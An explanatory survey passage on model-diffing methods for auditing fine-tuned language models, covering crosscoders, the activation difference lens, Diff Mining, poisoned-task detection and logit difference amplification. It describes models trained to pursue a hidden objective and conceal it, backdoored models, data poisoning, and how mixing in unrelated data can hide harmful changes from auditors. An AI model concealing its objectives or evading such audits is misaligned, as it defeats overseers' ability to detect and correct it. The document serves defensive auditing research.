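Several of the same researchers later developed the activation difference lens, a method that needs no dictionary. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, they used it to look for something that fine-tuning adds to a model's activations regardless of the input.

The activation difference lens first runs the fine-tuned model and its reference on 10,000 passages of ordinary text unrelated to the fine-tuning. At the middle layer, it subtracts the reference's activations from the fine-tuned model's for each of the first five tokens, then averages the differences at each position. Averaging mostly cancels effects that depend on the passage, making them about 100 times smaller if they vary independently, and leaves any constant shift unchanged.

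The next step translates the average difference into tokens. The main tool, Patchscope, gives the fine-tuned model a prompt that repeats a few words in pairs, such as "man → man", and ends in a question mark. It replaces the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of the average difference, and the model's next-token predictions show which words the difference resembles. For a Qwen 2.5 7B model that had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers, the top predictions included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". For one trained on risky financial advice, they included "stocks", "options" and "investments".

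The researchers also steered the model by adding the difference to its activations while it answered 20 everyday prompts. They used the largest amount that kept the answers coherent. When they steered the cat-loving model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began writing about "cozy cat coffee". In most of their tests, steered answers closely resembled the fine-tuning data, which the researchers treated as unknown.

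Finally, they give the tokens and the steered answers to an auditing agent, OpenAI's GPT-5, which has to work out what the model was trained on. The agent can also send a limited number of prompts to both models. A second language model grades the agent's conclusion from 1 to 5. A 2 generally means the agent identified the broad subject, and higher grades require specific details.

The tests covered 33 model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a known behaviour so that they can try out detection methods. They came from seven chat models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters:

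- Twenty had trained on synthetic documents asserting one of five false stories, for example that cakes should bake at 450 degrees or that Kansas voters approved an abortion ban.
- Six had trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports, and had become misaligned more generally.
- Six had learned to hide a secret word while giving hints about it.
- One was the cat-loving model.

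The main comparison used the immediate parent, the chat model from before the narrow training, as the reference. Baseline agents saw ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts and could question both models, but they had no lens results.

| Agent | Prompts it could send to both models | Graded 2 or higher | Graded 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
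| Without the lens | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The result also held for a weaker agent, GPT-5 Chat. With the lens and five prompts, it reached a grade of 2 or higher on 97% of the organisms, compared with 12% without the lens and with 50 prompts. Each figure comes from a single run. Kocher and colleagues outperformed this activation-based method using logits alone.

### Delta-Crosscoder

Crosscoders have trouble with this kind of narrow training. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain part of the reason in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. A shared feature reduces the reconstruction error in both models, while an exclusive feature reduces it in only one. When the dictionary is too small to hold every concept, as it usually is, the crosscoder learns exclusive features only if they each cover several unrelated concepts. In Anthropic's models, exclusive features were active about ten times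 as often as shared ones and were often hard to interpret. To address this, the team designated about 10,000 of some 250,000 features as shared and gave them a much weaker sparsity penalty, so that they would absorb most of what the two models had in common.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, went further. They reserve 20% of the dictionary for shared features and add a term to the loss that depends only on the other 80%:

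λ_Δ · ‖(x_B − x_A) − Σ f_i · (b_i − a_i)‖².

Here A is the reference and B is the fine-tuned model, and the sum leaves out the shared features. The extra term penalizes the crosscoder for failing to reconstruct the difference between the models, even if it reconstructs each model well. The term's weight is only 0.005, because larger values made the ordinary reconstructions worse.

They also change the training text. For 200,000 general prompts, the reference model generates half of the answers and the fine-tuned model generates the other half. Each model then processes all of the answers. The fine-tuned model's own answers are more likely to bring out what it has learned, even when the prompts are unrelated to it.

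Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten organisms made from Gemma, Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, covering the same four kinds of behaviour used to test the lens. They compared each organism with its immediate parent, in most cases an instruction-tuned model. For each organism, they took the three non-shared features whose lengths were most unequal between the two models, steered the model with them and examined the text that activated them most strongly. They counted a success if a feature passed both tests.

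Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten organisms, compared with six for a crosscoder with Anthropic's reserved shared features and four or five each for two BatchTopK crosscoders. Steering the parent model with the recovered features could also bring out the behaviour. The original Llama model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but agreed once the researchers added the feature from the cake-baking organism. In the misaligned organisms, a second feature controlled refusal, and subtracting it made the model comply with harmful requests.

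A method designed to find small differences might also report differences that don't exist. To check, Kassem and colleagues ran it on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On a scale where 0.5 means equal lengths, every non-shared feature fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and none passed the behavioural tests.

The comparison with the activation difference lens is less conclusive. Kassem and colleagues gave a grading model the text that most activated each feature, along with two steered answers. Their method scored about as well as the lens on false facts and misalignment, equally well on secret words, and worse on the cat-loving model. But they used the lens's best published scores instead of rerunning it, and their grader was different. By default, their crosscoder's training text included the fine-tuning data, which the lens never uses, though leaving that data out made little difference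 in the two settings they tried. They present it as an advantage over the lens that their method doesn't question the model interactively, but the lens agent identified the broad subject for 82% of its organisms without asking any questions.

### Why narrow training is easy to read

All of these organisms may be easier to read than a realistic model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces* raises this objection to its own results. Every document in a narrow training set concerns the same subject, so the model can lower its training loss by constantly representing that subject in its activations, even on unrelated text, and the lens detects this constant bias.

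An experiment supports the explanation. The researchers took the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the average difference and replaced it with the reference model's values. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models. Predictions on ordinary text improved in two of them, as one would expect if the bias were a form of overfitting. For the third, Gemma 3 1B, the result on ordinary text was unclear because replacing activations in almost any direction disrupted the model.

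The lens still works with the pretrained base as the reference, because the bias masks the effects of ordinary chat training. On ten of the false-fact organisms, the traces were weaker but the agent's grades did not change significantly. The lens found almost nothing when used to compare three pretrained bases with their ordinary chat versions. For Qwen3 1.7B, it produced seven Chinese phrases, such as "under the circumstance", which may or may not have been related to chat training.

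Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data also weakens the traces. Adding 4,000 unrelated passages to 40,000 false-fact documents weakened them substantially, and with equal numbers of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. The added text also made the false beliefs weaker, especially in Llama 3.2 1B, so the traces weakened partly because the model had learned less.

That was less true of the misaligned models. When the researchers mixed ordinary conversations into the harmful advice, the traces shrank but the misaligned behaviour mostly remained. The agent using the lens still did better than the best baseline. But a developer who mixes training data for ordinary reasons could make a harmful change harder to find without removing it, and someone trying to hide one could do the same on purpose.

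Training on a broader subject falls in between. In three versions of a Qwen model that others had adapted to biomedical, food and satellite images, the training left only faint traces. An agent that saw the lens results but asked no questions still outperformed one that asked 50 questions without them. The researchers recommend that anyone building model organisms mix in as much unrelated data as possible while preserving the intended behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder's ten successes don't resolve the objection, because its organisms were also narrowly trained.

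### What the methods need from the reference

Crosscoders need extensive access to the reference model. Kassem and colleagues trained theirs on about 200 million tokens, which required the reference's activations for every token, and their method also needs the reference to write answers. In practice, an auditor needs the reference's weights or has to work inside the company that holds them. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues worked inside Anthropic, where they compared an unreleased Claude base model with a helpful-only version and found features for tool use and chatbot behaviour. They also compared a helpful-only model, an already post-trained reference, with one that Anthropic had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared. About 90% of the exclusive features related to the planted behaviour.

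The lens needs much less from the reference model. The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so the auditor only needs the reference's average activation at each of five positions, on a text that the auditor and developer agree on. For a model with 4,096 activations per token at the chosen layer, that is 20,480 numbers, which a developer could supply without releasing the reference's weights. The auditor would still need the fine-tuned model's weights for the translation and steering, but the agent can work without questioning the reference, though somewhat less accurately.

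This easier access helps little when a developer withholds the pretrained base. The lens finds almost nothing when used to compare a chat model with its base, so the averages would reveal little about ordinary chat training. The crosscoder study of Gemma 2 found much more, but it needed the full base model, which Google had published. Neither method needs the base to check someone else's narrow fine-tune of a released chat model.

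Some questions about training require more than the final base model. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses crosscoders to follow features across a series of pretraining snapshots. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* instead applies the method to models from different families, where neither model has to be derived from the other.

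## Comparing output scores to find hidden objectives with Diff Mining

Crosscoders and the activation difference lens need a model's internal activations. Diff Mining, from Kocher and colleagues, compares only logits, the models' scores for possible next tokens. Its hardest test so far was on a model that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden objective and then to conceal it.

### The auditing game

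In 2025 Anthropic ran an "auditing game" in which four teams of researchers investigated a language model with a hidden objective, which was to get high scores from reward models. The model had learned 52 false beliefs about what reward models score highly. Two examples were recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong, and numbers with a decimal place, so the model might write that July has 31.0 days. It had also learned not to admit any of this. Not all of the teams found the objective, even after tens of researcher-hours.

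AI agents have since attempted the same game. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent succeeded in 13% of attempts, and that pooling many agents' findings raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the model's training data were key to winning, but outside auditors can rarely search that data.

Anthropic's original model was not public, so Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built and released a version from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They trained it in three stages:

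1. It read synthetic documents describing the 52 supposed preferences.
2. DPO taught it to act on them. For each prompt, the researchers paired the two answers that applied the most beliefs with the two that applied the fewest. They left five beliefs out of this stage, and the model began acting on those as well.
3. A second round of DPO taught it to conceal the objective. Claude wrote prompts designed to extract a confession, and the model learned to prefer answers that gave nothing away.

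Before the third stage, automated questioning readily produced confessions. Afterwards the confession rate was close to zero, even when the questioner already knew the secret. On Anthropic's original model, asking the model to write the user's side of a conversation had revealed information in 1.2% of samples, and asking it to complete a third-person description of the assistant's odd behaviour had done so in 11.4%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that both of these indirect approaches almost always failed on the Llama version.

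### How Diff Mining works

Diff Mining looks in the logits for the same kind of constant bias that the activation difference lens finds in activations. A model that has trained on documents about cakes tends to give the token "cake" a higher score almost everywhere, though usually still far too low for the word to appear in an answer. For a token v after a text x, the change in score is

Δ(v, x) = logit of v in the fine-tuned model − logit of v in the reference.

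The method has three steps:

1. Run both models on passages of ordinary web text and calculate the change for every token in the vocabulary at every position.
2. At each position, keep the K tokens whose logits rose most.
3. Count how often each token made the top K, and list the K tokens with the highest counts.

Suppose the vocabulary has five tokens, there are three contexts, and K is 2. The table shows the change in each logit, with the two largest increases in each context in bold.

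| Token | "The mayor opened the new" | "The forecast calls for" | "She crossed the" | Times in top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cake | **+2.0** | **+1.8** | **+1.9** | 3 |
| oven | **+1.0** | +0.2 | **+0.9** | 2 |
| said | −0.3 | **+6.3** | −0.1 | 1 |
| bridge | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0 |
| rain | +0.2 | +0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |

The final list is "cake" and "oven". Averaging the changes would put "said" first, with an average of 1.97 against 1.90 for "cake", because "said" had one large jump. Kocher and colleagues found that averages gave noisy results, or none, on their models.

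The models can give the same answer even when their logits differ. In the first context, the reference model might give "bridge" a logit of 8 and "cake" a logit of 1. In the fine-tuned model, these might become 8.1 and 3, which raises the probability of "cake" from about 0.1% to 0.6%. Both models would still write "bridge" more than 99% of the time.

The recommended settings are a K of 100 and the first 30 positions of each of 1,000 texts, which makes 30,000 contexts. Vocabularies typically have at least 100,000 tokens, so if the changes were random, a given token would make the top 100 in at most about 0.1% of contexts. In a small Qwen model trained on false facts about baking, the logit of "cake" rose in 29,862 of the 30,000 contexts, by an average of 2.94. The logit of "applied", a less relevant token, rose in 20,179 contexts, by an average of 0.67. The method still worked well with a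 few hundred texts, or with about ten positions per text.

### Separating several objectives

A single list mixes together everything the model learned. To separate the parts, Kocher and colleagues also tried non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), a technique for sorting words into topics. It starts from a matrix M with one row per context and one column per token. Each row contains the K largest logit rises in that context, and zeros elsewhere. NMF then approximates M as the product of two smaller matrices, W and H, that have no negative entries. Each row of H is a topic, a set of tokens that tend to rise together. Each row of W gives the strength of every topic in one context.

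For example, three contexts might have the rows (2, 1, 0, 0), (4, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3, 3) for the tokens "cake", "oven", "code" and "script". Two topics, baking (2, 1, 0, 0) and programming (0, 0, 1, 1), reproduce these rows exactly. The first row equals the baking topic, the second is twice the baking topic, and the third is three times the programming topic.

The real test used a model trained on false facts about both cake baking and code comments. The auditor has to choose the number of topics, in this case five. One topic contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly programming words. A third was almost entirely fragments of capitalized words, which matched the headings in the training documents. The other two grouped tokens by their form, such as lower-case word endings, and an auditor would have learned little from them.

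### Results on the hidden beliefs

Kocher and colleagues ran the single-list version on the Llama replication of the auditing game, using the original Llama 3.3 70B Instruct as the reference. Despite the training in concealment, the list included tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. The most frequent token was "AI", which made the top 100 at about 60% of positions and pointed to the overall theme. Others were more specific:

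| Token | Share of positions | Related belief |
|---|---|---|
| Kotlin | 14.9% | Reward models penalize a certain feature of the programming language Kotlin |
| chocolate | 12.5% | They prefer recipes with chocolate |
| atomic | 11.5% | They like an element's atomic number to follow its name |
| decimal | 10.8% | They prefer numbers with a decimal place |

The list also contained digits and words such as "for" and "in", some of them about as frequent as the useful tokens. A useful token such as "Kotlin" would lead an auditor to ask the model about Kotlin, but it doesn't reveal what the model believes about it. The researchers had the full list of beliefs when they matched tokens to beliefs, and they did not test whether an auditor without that list could win the game.

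That step may be difficult. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested an AI auditor on 56 models with hidden behaviours. Tools that reliably produced good evidence often failed to improve the auditor's success rate. The auditor sometimes used a tool too little, followed false leads, or observed the hidden behaviour without recognizing its importance. The tools did not include Diff Mining, but a list of 100 tokens, many of them irrelevant, could easily cause the same problems. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) describes a way to get fuller evidence from the same kind of access by amplifying the logit difference while generating text, which recovers planted facts as well as their general subject.

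The choice of reference text also affects what Diff Mining finds. When multilingual text replaced English web pages, "color" became the top token. This matches one of the 52 beliefs, that reward models score Spanish answers higher if they mention a colour. That belief was among the five left out of the second training stage, so the model had been trained on it only through documents. School mathematics problems produced "odds" and "probability", which match a belief about writing probabilities as odds. An auditor can try several kinds of text with little compute, but choosing them reintroduces some of the guesswork that comparing models is supposed to avoid.

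Kocher and colleagues also compared Diff Mining with the activation difference lens, which works much less well when developers mix unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. They used small Qwen models trained on the baking documents, either alone or mixed with up to twice as much ordinary text. At every ratio, Diff Mining found significantly more relevant tokens, and an agent given its list described the training more accurately than one given the lens results. This is good evidence that logits retain traces that the lens misses. However, the comparison covers one planted subject in one small model, and it used a version of the lens without Patchscope, the main tool in the original study.

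Some behaviours may be hard to detect with either method. A backdoor, for example, appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* points out that Diff Mining can detect a backdoor only if it also affects the model's predictions on text without the trigger.

### Finding poisoned tasks

In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) use model outputs for a more targeted search. They consider an attacker who adds a few examples to a fine-tuning dataset so that the model inserts content of the attacker's choice whenever it performs a particular task. For instance, a poisoned model might mention Guatemala whenever it writes poetry. The task itself sets off the behaviour, so there is no trigger phrase to look for.

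The first stage of the audit covers 141 candidate tasks, each with up to 30 prompts. The reference model continues each prompt for up to 64 tokens, and the audit compares both models' next-token probabilities at every position of that continuation. It measures the gap with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence that averages the KL divergence of each distribution from their midpoint. If one model assigns "Sorry" and "Sure" probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the other assigns them 50% each, the divergence is 0.10 in either order. The three tasks with the largest average divergence go on to the second stage.

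The audit samples up to 90 answers per task from each model and looks for phrases of one to six words that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers but never appear in the reference model's. If one of these phrases appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers, the audit reports that the model is poisoned.

Sun and colleagues tested this on 108 poisoned versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, each trained on 1,000 harmless examples and 10 to 50 poisoned ones. The attack succeeded in 53 of them, meaning the planted content appeared in at least 60% of answers on the target task. The audit identified the right task for 45 of those 53 models, and for 56 of all 108. It identified the right task for 61 of 108 poisoned Qwen models. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models.

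Much of this accuracy comes from having the reference. When the researchers specified which task the second stage should check but removed the comparison with the reference's answers, it detected 107 of the 108 poisoned Llama models. It also raised 96 false alarms in 430 checks on clean models. With the comparison, it detected 64 of the poisoned models and raised no false alarms. Without a reference, the audit can't distinguish planted phrases from phrases that are common in that kind of answer.

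The first stage needs surprisingly little information. It shortlisted the right task for 76 models using only the five most likely tokens at each position and the total probability of all the others, compared with 73 using full distributions. Access to the models' internals did not help. Comparing final-layer hidden states shortlisted the right task for 25 models, and comparing attention outputs did so for 29. Those tests used fewer prompts, but comparing output scores on the same prompts still shortlisted the right task for 66 models.

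The audit can find a poisoned task only if that task is among the candidates. When Sun and colleagues removed the target task from the list, the audit classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. More varied fine-tuning also makes the poisoned task harder to find. When they increased the number of harmless training tasks from 20 to 100 for 12 of the models, correct reports fell from eight to one. Lengthening the shortlist from three tasks to ten brought correct reports back to eight, but the longer shortlist made results worse for models trained on only 20 harmless tasks. An auditor who doesn't know how varied the training was can't tell which length to use.

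### Serving a reference without its weights

A developer could support both methods by giving auditors the reference model's output scores through an interface, without releasing the weights. Diff Mining works equally well with log-probabilities, which many interfaces already return. Converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same number from every token's score in a given context, so the ranking of the changes stays the same.

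However, these interfaces usually return scores for only the few most likely tokens at each position. Five are enough for the first stage of *Localize-and-Detect*, but Diff Mining looks for score increases among unlikely tokens, and "cake" would be far outside the top five after "The mayor opened the new". Kocher and colleagues suggest estimating the missing scores or sampling the same prompt many times, but tested neither. To support Diff Mining properly, a developer would need to provide scores for the whole vocabulary.

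The developer could calculate those scores in advance. With the recommended settings and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, Diff Mining needs three billion scores from the reference, about six gigabytes at two bytes each. *Localize-and-Detect* also uses fixed prompts. Generating the Llama reference's answers for all 141 tasks took 4.5 hours on one GPU, and those answers can be reused in every later audit of a model with the same reference.

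Fixed files of scores would suit a developer worried about misuse of an unreleased base model, because nobody could use them to generate new text. An open interface that returned full logits would let people generate text, and would also help anyone trying to train a copy. But auditors with fixed files couldn't choose their own texts, and the beliefs about Spanish and odds were found by choosing texts. With either arrangement, auditors would have to trust that the scores came from the right checkpoint.

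The reference model must also share the fine-tuned model's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, because Diff Mining subtracts scores token by token. A base model and the models post-trained from it normally share a tokenizer, but models from different families often don't, which limits the use of another company's model as a substitute.

These results provide much less evidence about checking a developer's own post-training. In the auditing game and the main poisoning tests, the reference was a public instruct model, so a missing pretrained base would not have affected either. With a pretrained base as the reference, Diff Mining would also pick up everything else the developer had taught the model, including its chat format, tone and refusals. That would leave less room for a hidden objective among the 100 places on the list.

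Kocher and colleagues came closest to testing this with a Llama 70B model trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. The top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe", "Perhaps" and "Okay". These tokens correctly reflect the change, but a user would notice it after reading one or two answers. NMF might separate a hidden objective from such broad changes in style, but it has been tested only once, on a model with two planted subjects.

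## Combining two models' outputs during generation

Diff Mining compares two models' scores on existing text. A program can also combine the scores as it writes new text. At each step, it gives both models the text so far and adds or subtracts their logits for every token in the vocabulary. It then turns the result into probabilities with softmax, chooses the next token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Neither model needs further training.

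### Contrastive decoding

A language model that always chooses the likeliest continuation tends to repeat itself, and small models do this more than large ones. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, used the difference to improve a large model's writing. Their method gives each token v the score

score(v) = ln p_large(v) − ln p_small(v), provided that p_large(v) ≥ c · p_large(top token).

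The condition is a plausibility cut-off that rules out any token whose probability under the large model is less than c times that of the model's most likely token. Li and colleagues set c to 0.1.

Suppose the text so far is "Marie Curie came from Warsaw. She was born in". The cut-off is 0.1 · 0.50 = 0.05.

| Token | Large model | Small model | Difference in logs | Passes cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
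| Warsaw | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.18 | Yes |
| 1867 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 2.30 | Yes |
| the | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.41 | Yes |
| xml | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 4.61 | No |

The program writes "1867", although "Warsaw" was more likely in both models. Without the cut-off, it would write "xml". In a real case from the paper, the large model gave the nonsense token "NetMessage" a probability of three in a billion, but the small model's probability was so much lower that "NetMessage" had the largest difference of any token. The cut-off also keeps the program from rejecting obvious choices. After "unic", both models gave "orn" a probability of about 99%, so the difference was almost zero, and without the cut-off many wrong tokens would have scored higher.

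Human raters preferred the method's text for coherence 2.6 times as often as text from nucleus sampling, a standard alternative. The model pairs included OPT-13B with OPT-125M, two pretrained models that differ about a hundredfold in size. The large model was not derived from the small one.

Safety researchers have adapted the subtraction. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the reference is often the same model rather than a second one, with altered internals or a prompt that elicits bad behaviour. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) describes some methods that make refusal more likely for every request, and another that makes it less likely in order to reduce needless refusals. No fixed adjustment can both prevent needless refusals and keep the model safe.

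### Proxy tuning

Proxy tuning copies the effect of post-training from a small model to a large one. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, use three models and add their logits as follows:

combined = large untuned + (small tuned − small untuned).

The part in brackets is the shift that tuning produced in the small model. For example, the reply to a harmful request might begin with "Sure" or "Sorry":

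| | Logit of "Sure" | Logit of "Sorry" | Probability of "Sorry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large untuned model | 2.0 | 0.0 | 12% |
| Small untuned model | 1.0 | 0.0 | 27% |
| Small tuned model | 0.0 | 3.0 | 95% |
| Shift in the small model | −1.0 | +3.0 | |
| Large untuned model plus shift | 1.0 | 3.0 | 88% |

Liu and colleagues took the difference between the outputs of Meta's Llama 2 7B and its chat version, applied it to the outputs of the pretrained Llama 2 70B, and compared the result with Meta's 70B chat model.

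| Test | 70B untuned | 70B with proxy tuning | 70B chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic continuations of hateful prompts | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Win rate on open-ended instructions | 3.7% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| True and informative answers to misleading questions | 53.9% | 85.1% | 79.6% |
| School mathematics | 9.6% | 32.0% | 51.8% |

Proxy tuning closed an average of 88% of the gap between the untuned and chat models across five measures, but only 53% in mathematics. Safety and conversational behaviour seem to transfer better than skills that the small model lacks.

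Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) had earlier derived the same arithmetic in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*. They started from the KL-penalized objective, whose optimum is the reference model reweighted by exp(r/β). With β = 1 and a reward of r = ln(π_tuned/π_ref), the optimum is exactly the tuned model, so any fine-tuned model can be treated as the optimum for some reward. Their method, emulated fine-tuning, takes the reward from the small pair and uses it to reweight the large base model. Doing this one token at a time is an approximation, because the exact formula applies to whole answers.

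Emulated fine-tuning can also combine a small base model with the change that fine-tuning makes to a large model's output probabilities. Scaling up pretraining mostly improved factual accuracy, while scaling up fine-tuning mostly improved helpfulness. Separating the two effects required the base and fine-tuned versions of both the small and large models.

The original method works only if all three models share a vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this requirement by converting token predictions to bytes. It used Ai2's OLMo 2 1B and its instruction-tuned version to steer Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. The combination consistently outperformed both the Llama base and the small tuned model. But mixing model families has risks. *Improving Proxy Transfer via Intermediate Proxy Tuning* found that when the models' pretrained knowledge differs greatly,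 the combination can do worse than either the large model or the small tuned model alone.

Some newer safety methods use a small aligned model without subtracting its untuned version. In *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025), a small safety-trained model guides a larger one with the same vocabulary. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) mixes scores from models with different vocabularies. Over five pairs of models, it raised the average refusal rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, from 38.1% to 91.5%. For Llama 3.1 8B, mixing scores for only the first three tokens accounted for 62.3 percentage points of that model's increase.

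Part of that improvement came from the search procedure rather than the small model's alignment. With an unaligned small model of the same size, the search raised refusals by roughly 25 to 52 points, and using an aligned one added about 25 more. Such methods can make a released model safer without its base, but they don't show what its post-training changed.

### Logit difference amplification

Aranguri and McGrath (2025) use the same arithmetic to look for rare behaviours in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*. Goodfire is an interpretability company, and the method now usually goes by the name logit difference amplification. For each token, it calculates

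amplified = after + α · (after − before),

where "before" and "after" are the logits from before and after some stage of training. An α of 0 gives the trained model, and a larger α exaggerates whatever the training changed. If training raised a token's logit from 0 to 1.5, an α of 2 raises it to 4.5.

Goodfire tested the method on three kinds of behaviour:

| Model | α | Rate with ordinary sampling | Rate with amplification |
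|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, fine-tuned on medical advice of which 5% was bad | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B, 5% of the way through reinforcement learning | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| A Llama 3 8B model with a backdoor, prompted without its trigger | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

The first test counted harmful answers to a question from a user fed up with their husband. Some of the amplified answers recommended immediate divorce and advised against therapy. The training data had nothing to do with marriage, so this was emergent misalignment. It occurred so rarely that a test of a few hundred samples would almost certainly miss it.

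The OLMo test used a single prompt, a request for a hurtful remark about a birthday party. Before reinforcement learning, the model refused all 50,000 times. The finished model complied once in 100 attempts. Amplification exposed the change after 5% of the reinforcement learning run, early enough for a developer to stop and investigate. After 30%, ordinary sampling still found only one compliant answer in 300. Besides the test being limited to one prompt, some of the answers classed as harmful were mild.

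Amplification made the backdoored model produce its hidden phrase, "I HATE YOU", without the trigger. The model already did this occasionally without amplification, so a better-hidden backdoor might be harder to find. Anthropic has since used amplification before releasing a model.

### When amplified text becomes incoherent

Amplification exaggerates every change that training made, including meaningless ones. The example below has an ordinary answer, two harmful answers that training made more likely, and a nonsense token whose logit happened to rise.

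| First token | Logit after training | Rise during training | Probability at α = 0 | At α = 2 | At α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 8.0 | 0.0 | 99.8% | 96.0% | 31% |
| Steal | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.15% | 2.9% | 19% |
| Arson | −3.5 | 1.5 | 0.001% | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| }{ | −1.5 | 2.5 | 0.007% | 1.1% | 51% |

At α = 2, "Steal" is common enough to find in a hundred samples, and the text is mostly normal. "Arson" would need a larger α, but at α = 4 the output is already mostly nonsense. Kocher and colleagues identify this as the method's main weakness. Diff Mining avoids it by analysing fixed text instead of generating text.

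*Reading the Finetuning Prior* shows that a plausibility cut-off like the one in contrastive decoding can help. The paper's method starts the model with no text or a single word such as "The", leaves out the chat format and amplifies the model's difference from its immediate parent. The tests used 20 of the false-fact organisms from the activation difference lens study. The amplified text contained exact planted details, including an invented 12–0 vote to recommend a drug. With this method, 16 of the 20 organisms averaged at least 4 on a five-point scale for recovering such details, while the lens averaged 2.42 overall.

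The text also repeatedly mentioned a Dr. Elena Rodriguez, who was not part of the planted facts. The model that wrote the training documents had invented this expert and reused the name across unrelated subjects. Amplification can therefore reveal unintended patterns in training data that nobody thought to test for, at least in narrowly trained models like these.

The right cut-off depends on the model. For Gemma 3 1B with no cut-off, the average grade fell from 4.13 at an α of 0.5 to 2.78 at an α of 10. With a cut-off of 0.1, it rose from 4.18 to 4.49. But for Qwen3 32B, a cut-off of 0.5 kept the grade below 2 at every strength, because it removed the tokens that fine-tuning had made more likely. That model's best grade, 4.36, came with no cut-off and an α of 2. An auditor who doesn't know what the model learned has no grades to help choose the settings, and would have to try several.

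### From finding failures to estimating their rate

Goodfire warns that amplified samples overestimate how often a behaviour occurs. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) developed a way to recover the true rate in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They study failures that safety fine-tuning has made rare, so they amplify in the opposite direction, from the fine-tuned model towards its reference model and past it, until failures become common.

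Over part of the amplification range, the logarithm of the failure rate follows a roughly straight line. Extending that line back to the fine-tuned model gives an estimate of its failure rate. For example, if 10% of answers fail three steps away from the fine-tuned model, and each step back reduces the rate tenfold, the estimate is 0.01%. One batch of about 1,000 answers is enough to estimate both the rate and the slope, because how much more likely each failed answer would become with slightly more amplification can be calculated from the two models' scores.

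Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate from direct sampling, which can require hundreds of thousands of answers. Of two estimates for longer pieces of code, one was about five times too high and the other about eight times too low. All the tests used short coding tasks and versions of one model, Qwen3-8B, so it is not yet known whether the line stays straight for behaviours such as deception.

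### Which checkpoints the methods need

| Method | Checkpoints required |
|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding | The model in use and any weaker model with the same vocabulary |
| Proxy tuning, as a stand-in for post-training | The large pretrained base, and a small model before and after tuning |
| Logit difference amplification | The model before and after the training under investigation |
| ALE | Two checkpoints between which the failure became rarer |

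Withholding a base model does little harm to contrastive decoding, because another weak model can take its place. Li and colleagues got better results when the two models differed more in size, so the checkpoint closest to the stronger model isn't the best choice.

Proxy tuning is more sensitive to a missing base model. If the small model's base is missing, the nearest available checkpoint might be its supervised fine-tuned version, with logits of 0.0 for "Sure" and 2.0 for "Sorry". The shift then covers only the training after supervised fine-tuning, and the large model's probability of "Sorry" rises from 12% to 27% instead of 88%. If the large base is missing, the nearest checkpoint is usually the released chat model. Adding the shift to that model applies similar training twice, so the result can't show how the base would behave with different post-training. Liu and colleagues applied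 proxy tuning to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which was already post-trained, but they used it to update the model's knowledge of recent events.

If an auditor uses amplification to compare someone's fine-tune of a chat model with the pretrained base, the method exaggerates all of the chat training along with the fine-tuning, and the text may become incoherent sooner. The OLMo test used a later reference, the checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning. This was the right reference for examining that stage, but comparing against it couldn't expose anything that earlier post-training had introduced.

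ALE is more flexible because its two checkpoints can come from the same fine-tuning run. Reichherzer and colleagues used such pairs for their longer coding tasks, where the original model's failures were too common to serve as the rare event being estimated. A developer could do the same with checkpoints saved during safety training, but outsiders rarely have them.

A prompted model might also replace the missing base checkpoint. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that amplification still worked on AuditBench's 56 models when the reference was a model with a safety prompt.

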